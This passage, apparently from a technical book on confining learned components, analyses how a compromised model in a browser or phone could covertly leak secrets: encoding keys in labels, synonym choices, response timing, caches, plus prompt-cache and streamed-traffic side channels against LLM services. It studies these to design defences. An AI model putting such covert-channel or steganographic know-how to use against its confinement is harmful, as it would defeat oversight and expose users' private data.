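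| The website that served the page | Whether the browser blocks the page | 1 bit |
| Someone watching the network | Whether the browser contacts a server for a second opinion | 1 bit |
| Another user of the same computer | Changes in speed and load | None from counting labels |

The table assumes that each observer sees nothing else. If an observer can tell when the advisor crashes, a crash is a fifth output, and five outputs can leak up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Differences in response time can add many more, and measuring those requires other methods. The browser can remove some of the extra outputs by treating a crash as *unknown* before anyone else sees the result.

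The format of an answer affects how much it can leak. If the advisor returned a score as a 32-bit number, one answer could leak up to 32 bits. A compromised advisor could hide data in decimal places that make no practical difference to the score. If the browser rounded each score to one of 16 levels, the limit would fall to 4 bits for anyone who sees only the rounded score.

### How the limit grows over many queries

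If an observer sees the labels for 1,000 queries, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the limit rises to log₂ 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2,000 bits. A compromised advisor can send a 128-bit key in 64 labels, two bits at a time. In general, *k* queries with *n* possible outputs each can leak up to *k* · log₂ *n* bits.

Actual leakage may be much lower. An honest advisor without randomness gives an unchanged page the same label every time, so 1,000 repetitions reveal no more than one. Leakage grows if each answer reveals something new about the same secret. Kawamoto and colleagues give the example of Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through other users. When users move and a route breaks, the sender has to set up a new one. An attacker who sees several routes from the same sender learns more than from a single route.

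Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory guards against leaks that build up over many answers. Suppose a compromised advisor reads a 128-bit login key on a bank's page and remembers it. An attacker's website then opens 128 pages. The advisor labels each page *phishing* or *safe* according to the next bit of the key, and the website detects which pages the browser blocks. After 128 pages, the website has the whole key without any contact with the bank's page.

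An advisor without memory can't do this, because it no longer has the key when it reads the attacker's pages. It can leak the key only through its label for the bank's page, so an observer of that label gets at most 2 bits each time the browser submits the page. The browser can enforce this by ending the process after every page. Ending it only when the user moves to a different site requires fewer restarts and still prevents the attack above, but a site's own pages can then build up a longer leak.

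Leakage can grow more slowly than the number of queries. Mestel proves that in systems without randomness and with a finite number of internal states, the maximum leakage grows either linearly or logarithmically over time. He interprets linear growth as dangerous and logarithmic growth as safe. Growth is logarithmic, for example, if an observer can see only the browser's first warning, after which the browser stops consulting the advisor. Over 1,000 queries, the warning can come after any one of them or not at all. These 1,001 possibilities allow just under 10 bits of leakage, compared with 2,000 bits for an observer who sees every label.

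Mestel also gives an efficient method for finding which kind of growth a system has. The method requires a complete description of the system's states, so it is better suited to the browser's rules for handling labels than to the learned model.

### Free text

Now suppose the advisor writes an explanation of 500 tokens, and each token can be any of 50,000. There are 50,000⁵⁰⁰ possible explanations, so the limit is 500 · log₂ 50,000, or about 7,800 bits. That is enough for 60 keys of 128 bits each. The limit is still correct, but it provides little assurance of safety because it doesn't rule out leaking almost any secret on the page in full.

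If the advisor is working as intended, its explanation would normally leak much less than 7,800 bits of private data. Most possible token sequences are nonsense that the model would never write, and explaining a phishing warning doesn't require including a login key. But a compromised advisor can write any text, including an ordinary-looking explanation that encodes the key in its choice of synonyms. With two equally natural options at each of 128 places in the text, it could send the whole key, and a filter searching for the key itself would find nothing.

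The browser could instead keep a list of 64 explanations written by its developers and let the advisor choose one by number. The label and the number together could leak at most 2 + 6 = 8 bits per page. The user would still learn why the page looked suspicious, though not in terms specific to that page.

The harm also depends on who reads the text. An explanation that repeats private details from the page on the screen does little harm if only the user sees it. If the browser also sends the explanation to its maker as feedback, the maker becomes an observer and could receive up to 7,800 bits per warning.

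### Android's hotword detector

Android counts the bits that leave one learned component in everyday use, the hotword detector. The detector recognises a hotword, a phrase such as "Hey Google" that wakes a voice assistant. It has to listen to the microphone all the time, which would be alarming if all that audio could reach the assistant. Android therefore runs the detector in an isolated process, and the system server, Android's central privileged process, controls what comes out.

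The observer is the voice assistant, which runs all the time once the user has selected it, according to Android Developers' *VoiceInteractionService*. Assistants normally have network access, so whatever reaches the assistant may also reach its maker's servers. The maker usually supplies the detector as well. This arrangement is therefore close to Lampson's, with the phone's user as the customer and the assistant's maker as the owner of the service.

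The code that lpeter reorganised in *Move the methods into Dsp session and Software session* handles a detection in the following steps:

1. A low-power audio chip picks up something that resembles the hotword, and the system server asks the isolated detector to check it.
2. The detector has three seconds to report a detection or a rejection.
3. If the detector reports a detection, the system server checks that the assistant has permission to receive the data. It then starts copying any audio streams that the detector attached.
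4. The system server passes the result to the assistant and logs how many bits left the isolated process.

#### How Android counts the bits

The counting method in the Android Open Source Project's *HotwordDetectedResult* (2021) adds up the fields of the result. For most fields, it counts the binary digits needed to write the largest permitted value:

| Field | Largest value | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|
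| Confidence level | 6 | 3 |
| Position of the hotword's end in the audio, in milliseconds | 3,600,000 | 22 |
| Duration of the hotword, in milliseconds | Set elsewhere in Android | Depends on that value |
| Audio channel with the clearest signal | 63 | 6 |
| Whether the detection relied on the user's own voice | Yes or no | 1 |
| Score | 255 | 8 |
| Score for the user's own voice | 255 | 8 |
| Which hotword the user said | 63 | 6 |
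| Extra data chosen by the assistant's developers | Limited in size | 8 per byte |

Excluding the duration and the extra data, a result with every field filled in counts as 54 bits. The fields vary between versions of Android, and another version from the Android Open Source Project adds a field for the strength of background sound.

These bits are the same unit as in min-entropy leakage, since a field with 256 possible values can leak at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits. A designer could reduce leakage by narrowing the position field, which takes up 22 of the 54 bits in the table because it allows any millisecond within an hour. If the detector could report only positions within the last 8 seconds, 13 bits would be enough.

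#### What the count leaves out

Android counts a field left at its default value as zero bits, even though a default value can also convey information. Suppose a compromised detector leaks one secret bit by setting the score to 0 or 1. Android counts zero bits for a score of 0 and 8 bits for a score of 1, but either score reveals the secret bit to the assistant. The limit on leakage depends on all the values the detector could have sent, not on the one it sent.

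This makes the logged figure for a single result unreliable, but it hardly affects the worst case. Including the defaults, the fields that add up to 54 bits have slightly fewer than 2⁵⁴ possible combinations. An auditor should therefore use the total for a full result rather than the smaller figures in the log.

The count's omission of audio is far more serious. A successful result can include audio streams, which the Android Open Source Project's *Hotword* change added to the result class. These streams can contain the hotword and the speech that follows it. At 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits a sample, one second of uncompressed speech takes up 256,000 bits, thousands of times as much as all the fixed fields together. The count also ignores an object that lets the assistant record the hotword's audio again from the phone's recent audio history.

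The system lets this audio through because, after a real hotword, the user wants the assistant to hear the request. But the detector decides whether there was a hotword, so a compromised detector could report a false detection and pass on a private conversation, and the bit count would look normal. Other protections have to deal with this, such as showing the user that the microphone is on.

#### Current limits

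The Android Open Source Project's *Compatibility Definition* lists what manufacturers must do for a device to count as compatible with Android. The edition for Android 17 sets these limits for hotword detectors on phones and other handheld devices:

- A successful detection may send out at most 100 bytes, or 800 bits, not counting audio streams.
- A rejection may send out at most 5 bits.
- The detector may send data out only when the system server has asked it to check for a hotword.
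- For each request triggered by the audio chip, the detector may receive at most 30 seconds of audio.
- The device must log the number of bytes in every transmission, and a debugging mode must log the contents so that security researchers can inspect them.
- The device must show the microphone indicator when a successful result reaches the assistant.

The much stricter limit on rejections makes sense because the user gets no sign that one has occurred, and because most of the audio the detector processes is not meant for the assistant. Still, 5 bits allow 32 different answers, so a compromised detector could report which of 32 topics the user was discussing, or spell out a word one letter at a time.

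The *Compatibility Definition* strongly recommends restarting the detector's process at least every hour or every 30 triggers from the audio chip, whichever comes first. This comes close to Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory, since a restart erases the process's own memory. If all 30 triggers end in rejections, the detector can send at most 150 bits between restarts, which is more than a 128-bit key but very little compared with a recording. Thirty successful detections allow 24,000 bits plus the audio, though the user would see the microphone indicator each time.

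Besides the system server, the detector may send data to Android's content capture service and to an on-device speech recogniser. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, the user has to trust these components or Android has to confine them too. Otherwise the detector could send them a conversation that it isn't allowed to send to the assistant.

#### The former limit of 20 training events a day

Android's developers once added a much wider route out of the detector. The Android Open Source Project's *Expand HDS API to allow egressing training data* let the detector send audio to the assistant for improving hotword models. The assistant needed a special permission, and the system server limited these transmissions to 20 per day by storing the date and a running count, which it reset at midnight UTC.

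This cap restricted the number of transmissions, but each one could be large. The Android Open Source Project's *Delete the unused HotwordTraining{Data, Audio}* later removed code that set the maximum size at 1 MB. Twenty transmissions a day could therefore carry up to 20 MB, or about 168 million bits. Each could hold roughly 10,000 times the 100 bytes allowed for a normal detection. Because the count reset daily, 40 transmissions could leave within a few minutes around midnight.

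The cap no longer applies, because Android has dropped the whole feature. Sheik removed both the route and the counter in *Revert "Expand HDS API to allow egressing training data*, on the grounds that Android was abandoning the training scheme they served.

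## Leakage through timing, caches and retained state

The phishing advisor's four labels can leak at most 2 bits per page, but the time at which a label arrives can leak more. Suppose a compromised advisor can choose among 1,000 delays, one millisecond apart, that an observer can distinguish. The 4,000 combinations of label and delay let one reply carry almost 12 bits, so the advisor could send a 128-bit key in 11 replies instead of 64. With a more precise clock, each reply could carry even more. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that the time of an action can in principle encode an unbounded amount of information.

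Memory use and shared hardware can leak information too. If the advisor needs more memory for longer pages, a program that can read the amount of free memory can estimate a page's length. A program on the same processor can also detect which of its own data the advisor has pushed out of the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Restricting the advisor's replies has no effect on either leak.

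### Side channels and covert channels

*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes covert channels, in which the sender and receiver cooperate, from side channels, in which the sender is an unwitting victim that leaks information through its normal operation. An honest phishing advisor creates a side channel if it takes longer to read longer pages. If the advisor were compromised, it could use its response time as a covert channel by deliberately delaying its replies.

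A defence that works against a side channel may fail against a covert channel. Small random delays can hide an honest advisor's timing from an observer with only a few measurements. But a compromised advisor can use longer delays that stand out from the noise, or repeat its message until the receiver gets it. Designers who want a guarantee therefore have to assume that the sender is cooperating with the receiver, because that gives the highest possible leakage rate.

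Security engineers traditionally worried less about covert channels because they require a program inside the system to send data deliberately. Spectre weakened that argument because an attacker can use it to make a non-malicious program send the data.

### Spectre and secrets within one process

A processor often reaches a branch in a program before determining which path the program will take. Instead of waiting, it predicts the path and continues, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers. According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), people had assumed that wrong predictions had no security implications.

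A processor may run instructions before it knows whether they are needed, and it doesn't restore the cache if it guessed wrong. Suppose a program checks that a position lies within a table before reading that entry. If the processor wrongly guesses that the check will pass, it may read a secret beyond the end of the table, then load another piece of memory whose location depends on the secret. It then discards both results, but the second piece of memory stays in the cache. An attacker who measures which memory is now fast to read can work out the secret.

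The program's check is correct, so there is no ordinary bug to fix, and rewriting the program in Rust would not help. Google (2018) warned that untrustworthy code might be able to read any memory in its own process. Browser makers changed their JavaScript compilers and gave websites less precise timers, but these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* (2018) reports that engineers on the V8 JavaScript engine increasingly saw no systematic alternative to Site Isolation, which puts different sites in different processes.

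An advisor that handles data from many sites should not share a process with any website's scripts. If the phishing advisor ran in a renderer and remembered pages from other sites, a hostile script might be able to read those pages. The renderer can still compute the advisor's three numbers, because it already holds the page they describe.

Separating processes does not completely prevent leakage, because the processes still share caches and other parts of the processor. Later attacks related to Spectre, such as MDS, leaked data between processes. Browser makers have to rely on the operating system and the hardware to prevent these attacks.

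### Shared prompt caches

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first token of its answer. For each token in the prompt, it computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A server can store these values and reuse them for any later prompt that begins with the same text. This technique, called prompt caching, saves computation and shortens the wait for the first token.

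If all users share one cache, an unusually fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services had this problem. They used two accounts, one for a simulated victim and one for an attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one that began with the same 4,750 letters. For comparison, they also timed completely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and counted a difference as evidence of caching only if the chance of seeing it without caching was below 1 in 100 million.

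The researchers first tested for caching within one account, then between users in the same organisation, and finally between unrelated users. In September and October 2024, they found caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI, shared a cache among all users of at least one model. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, not the chat model. After the researchers contacted them, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

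The audit could miss caching that had little effect on timing. DeepSeek's service reported using cached text, but Gu and colleagues found no measurable difference in speed. Its reports also showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Confirming a guess about a prompt is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one. Gu and colleagues could not extract prompts token by token in practice, because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token and one wrong token would ruin every later guess. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt might have put the guess in the cache. The risk is greater when the attacker knows a standard prompt except for a detail with only a few possible values, such as the name of the user's bank.

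#### Caches behind a gateway

Separate caches protect users only if the provider can tell them apart. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many model providers, normally through its own accounts. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) compared requests sent directly to three providers with requests sent through OpenRouter, in tests from November and December 2025. The table shows whether one customer's prompt produced cache hits for another.

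| Provider | Direct access | Through OpenRouter's accounts | Through OpenRouter with customers' own provider accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | Not detected | Reported for 100% of requests | Not detected |
| Fireworks | Not detected | Clear difference in timing | Not detected |
| OpenAI | Not detected | Reported for 4.8% of requests | Not detected |

Fahey counts all three providers as sharing caches through OpenRouter, but the result for OpenAI is far below the paper's detection threshold of 50%. That result still suggests occasional sharing, because the prompts were random and two customers would not have sent the same one by chance. The other two results are much stronger, though Fahey tested only one model from each provider.

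A browser can make the same mistake on the user's own computer. If it sends every website's requests to a language model as though they came from one client, the model process cannot keep a separate cache for each website. The browser therefore has to attach a website or session identifier to each request, and the model process has to use that identifier when it looks up cached text.

#### Separate caches or delayed replies

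Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user. They expect this to keep many of the performance benefits of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. But in *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) report that separating caches increased the median wait for the first token by about 45% for a model with 14 billion parameters under moderate load. The difference probably depends on the workload. Separate caches reduce performance only slightly if most of each prompt is personal, but much more if thousands of users send the same long instructions or document.

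Yan and Zhang instead share the cache but hide its effect on timing. Their system, Mirage, counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, it answers the first at normal speed. If a second follows soon after, it starts delaying replies until about 97% of uncached requests would have begun to receive an answer. It delays every token by the same amount, because holding back only the first would release the next few in a telltale burst. The GPU can work on other requests during the delay. In tests on three models, Mirage reduced the success of known attacks to almost the level of random guessing.

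The undelayed first attempt matters little for a long secret but more for a short one. If the user's bank is equally likely to be any of four, testing one name raises the attacker's chance of identifying it from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2. A provider can prevent this leak by delaying the first attempt too, but then the first honest user of each sensitive document also has to wait.

### Packet sizes in streamed answers

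Someone who watches an encrypted connection can't read the messages but can see their size and timing. Ordinary web encryption adds a small, constant number of bytes to each message, so a longer message is still longer after encryption. Many chatbots send their answers a token at a time, which gives the observer a long sequence of sizes and delays.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals the topic of a conversation. They used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic, and tested them on versions left out of training.

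For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored more than 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The researchers also projected that, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic, an observer could find at least 5–20% of the target conversations for 17 models without any false alarms.

That projection is less certain than it sounds, and McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 4,000. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for each target conversation, that rate would produce two or three false alarms per target. However, their classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer can be more confident after seeing several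 suspicious conversations from the same person than after seeing one.

They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that the defences protected unusually poorly:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Timing remains visible |
| Send tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
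| Insert fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

For most of the other models the researchers tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. They also thought random text probably made the attack impractical with current methods. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes or did not respond.

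These fixes have not stopped the leakage. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) found that encrypted traffic can reveal which model is answering and what category of prompt it received. When several agents work together, the traffic can also reveal the kind of task they are doing.

A service could stop leaking this sequence by sending the complete answer in one message of fixed size. If a server writes a 500-token explanation of a phishing warning at 50 tokens a second, the user would wait 10 seconds to read anything. Short answers would also use as much bandwidth as long ones. To hide how long the answer took to write, the server would also have to send every answer after the same delay. The phishing advisor on the user's computer avoids this because it returns only a label and sends nothing over the network.

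### Data left behind between users

An advisor can also leak data that was never erased. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast memory between programs, so one program could read values left there by another. The researchers used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers while running in a separate process from the model. The operating system kept the two processes' main memory separate, but this did not protect the data they had placed on the GPU. The manufacturers released or announced fixes for affected products.

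Different kinds of leftover data need different treatment:

| What remains | How to remove or separate it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier messages in a conversation | Start a new session | The model can't refer to them |
| Cached values for a prompt | Keep a separate cache for each user or site | The model repeats some work |
| Temporary values in main or GPU memory | Overwrite them before anyone else uses that memory | A short delay between users |
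| Information learned from a user's data | Keep separate weights for each user | More storage, and less data to learn from |

Chromium's guidelines call for separate sessions when several features use the same model. If those sessions run in the same process, as in Chrome's model service, a memory flaw can still expose one session's data to another. Ending the process after each request protects better against such flaws and also enforces Lampson's no-memory rule. Restarting a large model each time could add seconds, though the host can reduce this delay by keeping the read-only weights in main memory.

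Starting a new session or process does not remove what the model has learned. Suppose the phishing advisor adjusts its weights whenever a user marks a warning as wrong. One user does this for the login page of a small credit union. A second user of the same computer later notices that the advisor labels similar pages *safe*, although a new copy labels them *suspicious*. The second user can infer that someone else on the computer probably banks there. Keeping separate weights for each user would prevent this, as would not training on the device.

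### Time protection in seL4

An operating system normally controls which memory a program may use, but not how the program's activity affects the speed of other programs. Ge and colleagues added this second kind of control, which they call time protection, to the seL4 microkernel. In one case they consider, untrusted code processes private data and tries to send it to another program, much as a compromised advisor might.

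The design groups programs into security domains and prevents one domain from affecting another's timing. It has five requirements:

- **Clear the state of each processor core.** Before a different domain runs, the kernel empties the core's small caches and the records it uses to predict branches.
- **Divide the larger caches and the kernel.** Each domain gets its own part of the shared caches and its own copy of nearly all the kernel's code and data.
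- **Control the remaining shared data.** Programs' use of it must not create detectable differences in timing.
- **Use a fixed switching time.** Clearing a cache takes longer if a program has changed more of its contents, so the kernel always waits for the worst case.
- **Separate interrupts.** A domain must not be able to schedule a hardware signal that interrupts another domain.

Ge and colleagues showed why the kernel needs dividing by building a covert channel that used only system calls. The sender chose among different calls, and the receiver detected which parts of the cache the kernel had used. The channel carried 395 bits a second even though the two programs had separate parts of the cache, enough to send a 128-bit key in about a third of a second. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel made the leakage negligible.

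The design had a modest effect on performance. Switching between domains on the tested Intel processor took about 30 microseconds, excluding the fixed waiting time, compared with less than 1 microsecond normally. A system that switches every 10 milliseconds would spend about 0.3% of its time on this. Clearing every cache instead of dividing the larger ones would have taken 271 microseconds per switch. Dividing the caches slowed most of the test programs by less than 2%.

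One channel remained on the Intel processor. It appeared to come from the prefetcher, which loads data that a program may soon need and whose state software could not clear properly. The design also does not cover the connection between the processor and main memory. A sender can signal by varying how heavily it uses that connection while a receiver on another core measures how much capacity is left. Ge and colleagues avoid this by letting only one domain run at a time when confining untrusted code. Doing the same in a browser would mean pausing every website's scripts while the advisor worked.

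Researchers have been trying to extend seL4's confidentiality proof to timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposes that the system's designer set the waiting time for each domain and that the kernel enforce it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formally models the method. In that model, secrets may affect the caches and how long a domain switch takes, but the kernel clears or hides these effects before another domain can observe them. As with seL4's other proofs, the result applies only to hardware that behaves like the model.

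### Delaying replies

Time protection limits what other programs on the same computer can measure, but someone who receives a program's replies can still time them. The simplest defence is to delay every reply until the longest possible running time has passed. This works for short cryptographic operations, which have a predictable maximum. *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels* (Wei, Harris and colleagues) reports that this delay causes enormous overhead in general programs, where a rare input can take far longer than a typical one. Stopping the program at a time limit is faster, but some requests then get an incomplete answer or none.

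*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a separate component, the mitigator, that holds each output until a predicted time. In a simple version, the mitigator doubles the interval between outputs whenever the program has no output ready at the predicted time. An observer sees when a doubling happens but learns nothing from the timing of outputs that arrive on schedule.

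This makes it possible to limit the total leakage. If the program runs for *T* units of time, the interval can double only about log₂ *T* times. Each doubling can happen at any of at most *T* moments, so its timing reveals at most log₂ *T* bits. The total is therefore roughly:

leakage ≤ (log₂ *T*)²

Askarov and colleagues prove a bound on leakage that grows at this rate for the doubling scheme. Without a mitigator, leakage can grow in proportion to *T*. They also show that mitigators can meet any chosen limit on leakage, but a lower limit means slower replies.

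For the phishing advisor, the browser might start by returning every label after 10 milliseconds and double the delay whenever the advisor is late, up to 320 milliseconds. Because the delay has only six possible values and never decreases, the limit on what the delays can carry over 1,000 replies is just under 43 bits. The limit would be about 2,585 bits if the browser could choose each delay independently. The labels can still leak 2 bits each.

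Low total leakage does not protect every user equally. Wei and colleagues timed Chrome as it loaded 200 popular websites, then gave a simulated attacker three guesses at each site. With the doubling method, the attacker was right 10.7% of the time on average, but could identify almost 9% of the sites with over 90% accuracy. Some sites became easier to recognise because their loading times were close to a point where the delay doubled. These results are consistent with the mathematical bound, because fewer than 8 bits are enough to identify one of 200 sites.

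Random delays were unreliable too. A setting that reduced the attacker's accuracy to 17% for one graph-analysis program left it at 41.5% for the browser. Developers therefore need to test a defence on the inputs it protects least, as well as measure its average protection.

### What a website can time

A website can observe more of the phishing advisor's timing if the browser waits for a label before displaying the page. The website can then compare when it sent the page with when the page's script first runs. If the browser displays the page immediately, the script can't detect when a *safe* label arrives, but it may still detect when a warning interrupts the page. In either case, a script can repeatedly time its own calculations and check for slowdowns that suggest the advisor is using the processor.

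A website's operator usually knows what is on its own page, so the time taken to classify that page reveals little unless other pages affect it. Suppose the browser caches the label for each combination of the three numbers and shares the cache between sites. A hostile website could create a page with the same numbers as a particular bank's login page. A very fast reply would suggest that the user had recently visited the bank, or at least a page with the same numbers. The browser can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each site. A single queue for all tabs can also leak information, because a slow reply may mean that the advisor is busy with a page in another tab.

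A fixed response time could hide both effects. Suppose the advisor normally takes 20 milliseconds, finishes 99% of pages within 60 milliseconds and never takes more than 300, including time in the queue. If the browser always holds the page back for 300 milliseconds, the typical page appears 280 milliseconds later than necessary. If it displays the page immediately, only the warning is delayed, and the user is unlikely to have typed a password by then.

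The browser could instead reply after 60 milliseconds and return *unknown* if the advisor hasn't finished. This allows only four labels at one fixed time, so the limit stays at 2 bits per page. But about 1 page in 100 would get no useful label, and an attacker could make a phishing page slow to classify. Chrome's former 500-millisecond limit had this weakness.

Delaying the reply doesn't hide how long the advisor uses the processor. To hide that, the advisor would have to do about the same amount of work for every page. This is easy when the input is three numbers, because a small model can perform the same calculations whatever their values. An advisor that reads whole pages would have to cut or pad each page to a standard length. Short pages would then take as long to process as long ones, and the advisor would miss anything beyond the cut-off.

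## Limiting what the host does with advice

A perfectly isolated advisor still affects the world if the host follows its advice. If the browser blocks every page that the phishing advisor labels *phishing*, anyone who can influence the label can influence which sites the user visits. A tighter sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the label is supposed to reach the browser. The browser's developers can let the advisor choose only among acceptable options, limit the loss that bad advice can cause, or check the advice and fall back to a simpler rule if it fails the check.

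### The host as a confused deputy

A host that acts on advice with its own authority can become a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) traces the term to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler stored in a system directory, where it had permission to write because it kept usage statistics there. They could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler, unlike the customer, had permission to write there.

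According to Hardy, the problem arose because the compiler got its authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and could not specify which one it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing file.

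The browser can be misused in a similar way, though no file names are involved. Suppose a rival posts a customer review on a shop's page and fills it with phrases typical of phishing. The advisor labels the page *phishing*, and the browser blocks it. The rival had permission only to post a review, but has used the browser's power to keep people out of the shop. Lefeuvre and colleagues attribute confused deputies in divided programs to poor validation where the parts meet. Malformed replies are one cause, but every message in this case is valid.

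*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns how untrustworthy data may influence trusted data. A browser can't rule out all such influence, since advice that influenced nothing would be useless. But it can choose the target itself by applying each label only to the page it has just submitted, so that a compromised advisor can affect only that page. If the advisor instead returned an address along with each label, a compromised one could get any site blocked.

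### Offering only acceptable options

The simplest way to limit the harm from bad advice is to let the advisor choose only among options that the host could accept anyway. The learned inlining advisor in the LLVM compiler works this way. It advises whether to inline a function call, which means replacing the call with a copy of the function's code. If a program calls a function that squares a number, and the number is always 5, inlining lets the compiler simplify the call to 25. But copying a long function into 100 places usually makes the program larger. If inlining is legal for a call, the program does the same thing whether or not the compiler inlines it.

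LLVM's *MLInlineAdvisor.cpp* contains the code that decides when to consult the model. For each call, it does roughly the following:

1. If the program can never reach the call, LLVM leaves it alone.
2. If the programmer has marked the function as one never to inline, or if the function is calling itself, LLVM doesn't inline the call.
3. If the programmer has required inlining, LLVM inlines the call without consulting the model.
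4. For any other call, LLVM checks whether inlining would be correct. If not, it refuses, again without consulting the model.
5. If both choices are still open, LLVM gives the model a fixed list of numbers, such as how many places use the function and how many of the call's arguments are constants. The model returns yes or no.
6. If the answer is yes, the compiler's ordinary inlining code makes the copy.

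LLVM's guide *Machine Learning* describes the same separation for register allocation. Registers are the processor's fastest storage, and when they run out, the compiler has to evict a value. LLVM excludes the values that must stay where they are, and the model picks one of the others by number.

Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Magellan* that the compiler's output is correct under any inlining policy because the legality check comes first. This depends on the check and the copying code being correct. A strange policy may also trigger bugs elsewhere in the compiler that the usual inlining choices never reach. The guarantee covers only the model's answers, so limiting the options doesn't replace a process boundary. This limitation matters little for LLVM's production models, which developers convert into simple arithmetic routines when they build the compiler, but much more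 for an advisor loaded as a plug-in.

#### What the inlining advice achieved

In 2021, Trofin and colleagues reported that learned models produced programs up to 7% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rules for minimising size did. Consulting the model added about 1% to total compilation time. Four months later, after changes to both the compiler and the test programs, the same models still beat the hand-written rules, but by a smaller margin. Trofin and colleagues later reported a 6.3% reduction in the size of compiled C++ files on the Fuchsia operating system.

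The advice could also make programs slower. In an experiment described in a Chromium code change, switching off the learned inliner in high-end builds improved the browser's Speedometer 2.0 score by about 2%. The model had been trained to reduce size, so this result didn't mean it was faulty. Even when every option is correct, many can be poor choices for a particular purpose.

A later experiment suggests that an advisor that never recommends inlining can make a large program much slower, though the program still works. In their *Magellan* slides for an October 2025 developers' meeting, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) describe a search for a faster inlining policy that began 33% behind LLVM's normal rules. In their 2026 paper, they describe this kind of search as starting from a policy that never recommends inlining.

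LLVM supports learned models for inlining to reduce code size and for choosing which values to evict from registers. The 2025 slides list Chrome on mobile devices, Fuchsia and Android's Google Search app as users of the inlining model. In July 2026, *Add TOSA -> EmitC tests for MLGO mock models* (Ghiban, 2026) added tests for a new way of compiling such models that will remove LLVM's dependence on an outside machine-learning framework.

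Google's researchers are also trying to replace the model with ordinary code. Their system, Magellan, uses a language model to write inlining rules in C++ and an automated search to improve them. Chen and colleagues report that the resulting rule reduced the size of more than ten production programs by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for the neural network. The rule has 143 lines of code, against 2,115 in the hand-written version, though it is designed only to reduce size. A person can read the rule before it goes into the compiler, and the finished compiler then has no model to isolate. That review is important because generated C++ can call any function available to it, whereas the neural network can only output yes or no.

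#### Acceptable options for the phishing browser

The browser's developers can apply LLVM's approach by deciding what each label may cause and then assuming that the label is wrong. Suppose the browser already has a list of known phishing sites, which it blocks regardless of the advisor's answer:

| Label | What the browser does | Worst result if the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *safe* | Nothing more | The user has the same protection as without an advisor |
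| *unknown* | Nothing more | The same as for *safe* |
| *suspicious* | Asks a server for a second opinion | An unnecessary request, which reveals a little about the page |
| *phishing* | Stops filling in passwords automatically and shows a warning that the user can dismiss | A delay for the user and lost business for an honest site |

In this design the advisor can add protection but never remove it. A phishing page labelled *safe* has no advantage over the same page in a browser without an advisor, unless the browser displays the label. Users who see a green "safe" badge might trust the page more than they would have without it.

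The design also limits the damage from the rival's false review, since customers can dismiss the warning and continue to the shop. But people can also dismiss correct warnings. If the developers consider that unacceptable, they can let the browser block a page when the server's second opinion matches the advisor's.

### Bounding the loss from bad advice

When a decision has no set of options that all keep losses low, the host can still follow advice cautiously enough to limit how much it loses if the advice is wrong. The standard example is the ski-rental problem, analysed in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), the full version of a 2018 conference paper.

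A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for *b* units. The skier doesn't know how many days the skiing will last. If it lasts *x* days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of *x* and *b*. A learned model predicts that it will last *y* days.

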